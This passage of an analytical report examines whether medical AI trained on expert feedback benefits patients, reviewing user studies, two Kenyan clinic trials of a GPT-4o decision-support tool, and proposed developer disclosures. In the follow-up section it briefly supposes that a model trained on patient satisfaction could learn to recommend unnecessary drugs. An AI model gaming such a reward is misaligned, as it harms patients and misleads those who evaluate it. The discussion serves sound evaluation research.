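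The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these problems well. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. An answer in a simulated conversation could therefore score well on a physician's rubric even though a real user would never have obtained it or would have misunderstood it.

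The participants were acting out cases, not making decisions about their own health. They used the models in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also did not vary who had judged the models' answers in training, so the study offers evidence about the limits of expert approval as a measure but does not test the effects of expert feedback.

### Patients in Kenyan clinics

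Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, measured what happened to patients. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three or four years of training. A tool called AI Consult used GPT-4o to review their notes during visits and showed a yellow or red alert for possible errors. The clinicians made the final decisions.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. It also used the selection process described in the HealthBench paper to choose the 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. The raters, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it.

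Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. The tool also encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Since the raters saw only the notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

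Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the visits, and their ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had been adjusting their notes to meet one language model's criteria, which may have improved their ratings from the others too. But the physicians' inconsistency would also make a real difference look smaller, so their lower figures are not necessarily more accurate.

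Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The follow-up calls did show a conflict between experts and patients. When physicians judged that a clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% when all the medicine was appropriate. Perhaps patients who expected antibiotics were satisfied when they got them. A model trained on patients' satisfaction could learn to recommend unnecessary drugs. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data, and patients who received inappropriate medicine may have had different illnesses.

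In the second study, a randomized trial titled *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not go away. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an independent panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes.

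The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each result with and without the tool. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Result | Who judged it | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | Physicians | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | Physicians | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| High satisfaction | Patients | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
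| Treatment failure | Experts reviewing what happened to the patient | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The physicians clearly preferred the care given with the tool, and patients noticed no difference. The result for treatment failure is uncertain. Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool, at 2.2% compared with 2.0%. The 23% decrease that Michigan Public describes comes from the adjusted odds ratio. The adjustment matters because the two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At the largest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

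The trial therefore does not establish whether the physicians' approval corresponded to a benefit for patients. The tool may have prevented a modest number of treatment failures, or none. Agweyu and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely.

Good advice may also have had little effect because clinicians often did not follow it fully. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

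### What patient outcomes can and cannot settle

Measuring patient outcomes is valuable because experts and users can both be wrong. A trial can reveal an error that every doctor on a grading panel shares, as one did with the heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s.

Bad outcomes are rare in primary care, so a trial needs many patients to detect a difference in them. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would require about 146,000 patients, even without allowing for differences between clinicians. The difference between a model trained on doctors' feedback and one trained on crowdworkers' might be even smaller.

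A later diagnosis is easier to study than death or recovery. *SymptomAI* (2026) evaluates a symptom-checking chatbot against the diagnosis participants reported receiving from the clinicians who treated them. An answer counts as correct if that diagnosis is among the chatbot's top five. For comparison, three clinicians also made diagnoses from 517 of the conversations. But the evaluation excludes conversations with too little information for a medical assessment, and Bean and colleagues found that users often leave out information a model needs.

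A good outcome also does not show how a model reached its advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about jaw pain and 20 of them have a heart problem. An approval-imitating policy that recommends an ambulance to everyone would save as many of those 20 as a grounded policy that recommends one only to them. A study that counted only deaths would find no difference. Counting unnecessary ambulance trips would show the difference, but it would not show whether the more accurate policy weighed the symptoms or relied on a cue that happened to work for those patients.

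Bad outcomes can be just as hard to interpret. In the first Kenyan study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The death is not evidence against the model's advice, and an outcome record without the hidden alerts would not show that the model had warned of a problem.

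### Disclosures that would permit a test

Developers could make their claims about expert feedback testable without publishing all their data. They could start by stating, for each field, how many of the judgments used in training came from qualified experts, crowdworkers, ordinary users and other models. They should count these separately from judgments used only for testing. OpenAI did not make that distinction when it reported a total of 700,000 reviewed answers.

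Developers could also report how often the experts agreed with each other and how often they approved an answer. OpenAI reports that, for the sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. An agreement rate of 74% would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.48 if the clinicians approved half of the answers, but only 0.19 if they approved 80%.

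The final graders should come from outside the network that supplied the training feedback and wrote the test. Developers could, for example, recruit a panel through a medical college and have it write its own criteria before it sees any answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help improved accuracy in 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians, but it also led to false reliance. The physicians were not told in their invitations that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. Experts who see a fluent answer before writing their criteria may likewise grade it too generously.

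The most useful disclosure would be access to saved copies of the model from just before and just after training on expert feedback, with the same system prompt and filters. Outsiders could then run paired tests on these copies and a third trained on lay raters' judgments of the same answers.

A developer that will not share these copies could publish a smaller comparison that separates the effect of the model from that of its safeguards. It would run the old and new models on the same conversations, testing each model with the old safeguards and again with the new ones. Suppose the old model gives bad answers in 10% of conversations with the old safeguards and 4% with the new ones, while the new model gives them in 9% and 3.5%. Most of the improvement would then come from the safeguards, and expert feedback could account for at most a small part of it.
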